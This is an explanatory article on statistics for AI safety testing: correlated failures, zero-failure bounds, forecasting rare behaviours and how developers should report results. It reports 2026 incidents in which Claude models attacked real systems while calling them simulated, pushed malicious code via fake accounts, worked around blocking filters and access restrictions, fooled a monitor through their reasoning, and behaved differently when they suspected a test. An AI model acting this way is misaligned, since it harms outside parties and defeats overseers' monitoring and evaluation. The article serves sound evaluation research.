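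Voting nearly eliminates A's failures but doesn't reduce B's, because three copies of B have the same weights and make the same mistake. The benefit shrinks quickly as the correlation between the copies' failures rises. For M, voting removes only about a sixth of the failures.

Shared weights also affect how many copies can fail at once. If 1,000 copies of A receive the same prompt, about ten will fail. If 1,000 copies of B receive it, there is a 99% chance that none will fail and a 1% chance that all of them will. The expected number of failures is ten in both cases, but a company that can deal with ten failures may not be able to deal with a thousand at once.

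### Copies and monitors that fail together

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had gained access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 mistook the same real company for the fictional target in all four separate runs of the same exercise, so a vote among those runs would not have caught the mistake.

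A vote among different models should be safer because their failures overlap less. But the models in Chang and colleagues' experiment tended to fail on the same requests, so their votes would be far from independent.

The same problem affects monitors, which are models that check another model's work. If a model fails 1% of the time and its monitor misses 1% of those failures, only 0.01% of responses will be undetected failures. But the monitor may still miss nearly every failure of a particular type.

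Anthropic found such a case when it tested one of its monitors, based on Claude Opus 4.8, on the most serious of the four incidents, in which Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated while attacking real systems. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions when it could read this reasoning, but about 50% when Anthropic removed it. The claim that the surroundings were simulated had evidently affected the monitor's judgements as well as the model's. Anthropic reports that its newer monitors, which it built to block attempts to leave a sandbox, catch this kind of behaviour reliably.

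### What zero failures can prove

Serious failures are often rare enough that a test finds none. If a model fails with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

With 1,000 independent trials, the limit is about 0.3%. At that limit, a system that handled a million requests a day would fail about 3,000 times a day.

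Repeated samples of the same prompt are not independent, so they provide less information. With *S* samples per prompt and a within-prompt correlation of ρ, the effective number of trials is

*n* / (1 + (*S* − 1)ρ).

If the 1,000 trials consist of 100 prompts with ten samples each, and ρ is 0.5, the effective number of trials is 1,000/5.5, or about 182, which raises the upper limit to about 1.6%. This figure is approximate because the exact limit also depends on how failure rates vary across prompts. The limit would be about 1.0% if the rates followed a beta distribution like model M's, and about 1.5% if every bad prompt failed half the time.

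A tester who sees no failures also can't estimate the correlation ρ from the results, because every response has the same score. Without other evidence, the cautious choice is to assume a correlation of 1, in which case only the number of prompts matters. For 100 prompts, the upper limit on the failure rate is then about 3%. Collecting one response to each of 1,000 different prompts would give a limit of 0.3% whatever the correlation.

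Very rare failures remain impractical to rule out by testing. To show with the same confidence that a failure rate is below one in a million, a tester would need about three million independent trials without a failure. Realistic prompts don't solve this. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) points out that OpenAI's simulation of deployment estimates how common behaviours are but loses resolution when they are rare enough.

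### Forecasting rare failures from smaller tests

Tests could detect more if they measured how close each prompt came to causing a failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) does this with a prompt's elicitation probability, the probability that a response to that prompt will show a given behaviour. A prompt that has produced only refusals may still have an elicitation probability of one in 10,000. Testers can estimate this probability by sampling many responses or, for a specific harmful text, calculate it from the model's token probabilities.

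Jones and colleagues found that the highest elicitation probability grows predictably with the number of prompts. They converted each probability *p* into a score, −ln(−ln *p*), fitted a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of how rare such scores are, and extended the line to larger numbers of prompts. On this line, each tenfold increase in prompts multiplies −ln *p* by the same factor.

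For example, suppose the worst of 100 prompts causes a failure with probability *p* = 0.01%, and the worst of 1,000 does so with probability 0.1%. This tenfold increase in prompts multiplies −ln *p* by 0.75, from 9.21 to 6.91. Two more tenfold increases would reduce it to 3.89, so the worst of 100,000 prompts should cause a failure about 2.1% of the time.

The same line gives estimates of two different dangers. One is the share of prompts that fail more often than some threshold, which is what matters for a model like B. The other is the chance of at least one failure when each of *n* prompts gets one response:

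1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ).

This can be high even when no single prompt fails often, as with model A.

Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the risk at 90,000. For dangerous chemical and biological instructions, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings, forecasts of the worst prompt's risk were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts instead of only the worst ones.

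Jones and colleagues also applied the method to 100,000 system prompts, which makes it relevant to claims about every configuration. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions in which one option was, for instance, to seek power or avoid being taken offline. Where no tested system prompt had made the model favour the bad option, forecasts of that option's probability under the worst system prompt were off by 0.14 on average. They caution that these answers may not match how a model behaves on open-ended prompts.

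The forecasts depend on the test prompts coming from the same population as the prompts in use, and the experiments extended the forecasts by a factor of at most 1,000. According to *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026), the forecasts can be far too low if the test lacks a rare kind of input that users send. On real prompts marked as toxic, the method underestimated how likely a response was to begin with an offensive word in all 11 models tested. The paper proposes training models so that their failures are easier to forecast. In one experiment on jailbreaking and another in a simple simulated world, this reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 and lowered the worst-case risk.

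Repeated sampling can also change which model looks safer. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama 3.1 8B always chose the most likely token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 random samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. For Olmo 3 7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. Llama initially failed on fewer requests than Qwen2.5 7B, but it had failed on more after 1,000 samples per request.

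The figures for 10,000 samples are very sensitive to mistakes by the judge model. If a judge flagged one in 10,000 harmless answers as harmful, a model that never gave a harmful answer would appear to fail on about 63% of requests.

Sampling this much takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues developed a shortcut. They steer the model's activations to create an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often, then sample from it. They weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe version. An answer that the unsafe version produces 1,000 times as often as the original counts as one-thousandth of a failure. With 500 samples, the method can estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000. It requires access to the model's activations and token probabilities.

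Rewriting a request without trying to get around the model's safety training sometimes changed the estimated risk by several orders of magnitude. Estimates for a set of requests were more informative and predicted both the average and worst risk on new requests.

### What averages missed in the 2026 incidents

After finding the four incidents, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts from its evaluations, training and other internal work, and found no other cases as serious. The incidents involved seven runs, or about one in 69 million transcripts. But when Anthropic recreated the conditions in a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into someone else's system, in 82% of 150 runs. Claude Opus 5 did so in 31% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%.

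These figures are compatible because the dangerous conditions were extremely rare in the records. In the simulation, the task had no permitted solution and the model auditing Claude was trying to provoke misconduct, which probably raised the rates. Anthropic doesn't know how often similar conditions arise in ordinary use. Before the incidents, it had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real, and an average can't reveal a problem in a configuration that the sample leaves out.

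A separate incident in July 2026 shows how much the choice of average matters. During tests by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real developer's project. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the institute had run seven models a total of 122 times and found actions outside the permitted scope in ten runs, or 8%. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of the ten to Mythos 5, which was run 43 times, a rate of 21% (95% interval about 11 to 35%, if the runs were independent). The tenth was in one of 35 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

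The rate was higher still in exercises that mistakenly prohibited the network a model needed for the intended solution. Mythos 5 tried the prohibited route in seven of ten runs of those exercises. This count is separate from the count of out-of-scope actions on the real internet, but it shows that one error in the instructions can matter more than the overall rate suggests.

The same weights took no out-of-scope action in the other 34 runs. If the true rate were 21%, a tester who ran the model five times would have about a 31% chance of seeing no out-of-scope action. A single run can also make a model look better than it is. In one of the four earlier incidents, an internal research model stopped its attack once it recognised that its target was real. When Anthropic reran the model from that point, it stopped only about 5.5% of the time.

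Anthropic had also seen a small warning sign before it released Mythos 5. It had trained two versions, one without some of the exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. That version scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the variation Anthropic had seen between earlier training runs. Employees found it more usable, so Anthropic released it. The company now thinks it was a mistake to leave out the exercises.

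A difference within the normal range can still be real. In a later experiment, Anthropic took an intermediate stage of Mythos 5 and trained a copy of it with more alignment exercises. On a scale from 1 to 10, the copy's average score for biased reasoning was 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model. To conclude that two versions are equally safe, evaluators should first choose the largest difference they will accept, then collect enough data to rule out a larger one.

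Averages can also combine failures of different severity. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website or worked around a restriction on access to data. The company judged these cases significantly less severe than the earlier incidents. Counting all of them as equal failures would hide the serious ones, but the smaller boundary violations also form a pattern that a count of break-ins alone would miss.

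### When a model recognises a test

A tester can control the prompt and the scaffold, but not whether the model suspects a test. Suppose a model fails 0.1% of the time when it suspects a test and 5% of the time when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 95% of evaluations and 10% of real uses, its failure rate will be about 0.35% in evaluations and 4.5% in use. Repeated evaluations would give nearly the same result every time, so the model's character would look stable even though the evaluations underestimated its failure rate in use by a factor of 13.

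The UK AI Security Institute encountered this problem when it investigated its own incident. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) tested several models in a simulation that resumed the task from just before the attack. Newer Anthropic models attacked less often, and Claude Opus 5.5 produced no attacks. But Opus 5.5 also mentioned more often in its reasoning that it might be in an alignment test, and models that suspected this generally didn't attack. The researchers excluded GPT-6 Astra from this part of the study because it recognised the simulation too often.

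XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic suggests better alignment training may have contributed to the improvement, while the institute can't rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised the evaluation. Both explanations could be true. Anthropic's experiment with additional alignment exercises supports its explanation, but the copies it compared might have differed in how readily they recognised a test.

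Suspecting that a situation is fake can also make a model behave worse in a test than in real use. In Anthropic's simulated replication, models took severely harmful actions only when they treated at least part of the situation as fake, which was correct. A model that acts more aggressively in a game may be harmless elsewhere, but Mythos 5 had given the same justification, that the situation was at least partly fake, while attacking real systems. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating misconduct as important evidence even when a model correctly identifies a simulation.

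Asking a model what it believes isn't enough to predict what it will do. Järviniemi and colleagues added up to 16 pieces of information to Mythos 5's summary of its earlier work, all indicating that the developer was a real person with no connection to the test. The more they added, the more often the model said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person. But it still attacked in every sample when it resumed the task. Even after they added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 samples.

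Järviniemi and colleagues found that six of the seven models they tested often attacked in situations where, when asked, the models acknowledged that doing so would harm real people. This gap between answers and actions was clear in just three models when they asked only whether the developer was real. The researchers suggest that alignment training may generalise less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions. If so, good answers in an interview would be weak evidence for a guarantee about how models behave as agents, much as questionnaires were poor predictors of conduct.

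Safer testing could make models more likely to recognise that they are being tested. The institute no longer enables internet access by default in its cybersecurity tests, and *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has cut live web access for its internal evaluations. This protects outsiders, but models may find it easier to recognise a test when the websites are simulated. Testers should measure how often models suspect a test and report failure rates separately for runs with and without signs of suspicion. Some runs without such signs may still involve suspicion that the model did not mention.

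### Arguments about stable character

The main argument for stable character is that it lets test results carry over to new settings. If a model's honesty hardly varied across languages, tasks and scaffolds, testing it in a few of them would give good evidence about the rest. Testers could then support a guarantee that covers untested uses. There is some experimental support for this. Kutasov and colleagues reduced a model's misbehaviour by training it to give ethical advice in situations quite different from those in which it misbehaved.

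The same argument applies to bad character. A stable tendency to put the task ahead of other people's interests would appear in every copy and every setting that triggered it. It might also resist correction. Mythos 5 continued despite most of the evidence that researchers added, and when they tested a filter that blocked dangerous actions, the model often tried to work around it.

Opus 4.7's misconduct was easier to correct. In replays of its incident, the model engaged with the real company's system in 69% of samples. Adding evidence that the company was real barely changed this rate (67%), but a notice that access was not permitted lowered it to 23%, and a forceful instruction from the operator lowered it to zero. This sensitivity also means that a developer who relies on the instruction is unprotected whenever someone removes it.

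When a model's character is fragile, small changes in wording, tools or conversation history can alter its judgement, so each test result covers little more than the configuration tested. An operator who changes the system prompt may then need to run new tests, even though the weights are the same. A new version of the model raises the same problem.

On the other hand, stable failures are easier to find and repair than random ones. Once a tester finds a prompt on which model B fails, the developer can reproduce the failure, fix it and confirm that the fix worked. Model A has no particular prompt on which it reliably fails, so a clean result after a repair may be luck. A harmful tendency that appears only when the model detects no sign of a test would combine the disadvantages of both, since it could occur consistently in use but not show up in testing.

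### What developers should report

Readers need enough detail to judge which of these situations applies. A single score, such as "99% safe", doesn't show whether the failures are scattered or concentrated, or which configurations the developer tested. A useful report would include the following.

| Item | What to publish |
|---|---|
| Configuration | Dated model version, system prompt, scaffold, tools, reasoning setting and language |
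| Sampling | Number of prompts, how the developer chose them, and number of samples per prompt |
| Scoring | Definition of a failure, levels of severity, and the judge's measured error rate |
| Uncertainty | Intervals that allow for repeated prompts, including when there are no failures |
| Worst cells | Configurations and types of prompt with the highest failure rates, and how many the developer compared |
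| Test recognition | Share of runs in which the model suspected a test, with failure rates for both groups |
| Retests | Changes that require a new test, and results before and after each update |

Developers should retest the configurations with the highest failure rates on fresh samples, because the highest of many measured rates is usually partly due to chance. Suppose 50 configurations all fail 1% of the time and a developer tests each one 100 times. It is more likely than not that at least one will show a failure rate of 4% or more. A retest will separate configurations that are actually worse from those that were unlucky. The report should include both results, so that a developer can't replace a bad first result with a better second one.

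Retests after an update should reuse the old prompts, so that the comparison is fair, and add new ones that the developer has not used in training.

These tests also have to be large enough to detect a change that matters. If each version is tested on a separate set of independent prompts, a developer would need about 2,300 prompts per version for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 1% to 2%. With 200 per version, the chance would be about 13%. Finding "no significant change" in a test that small is not enough reason to extend the old guarantee to the new version.
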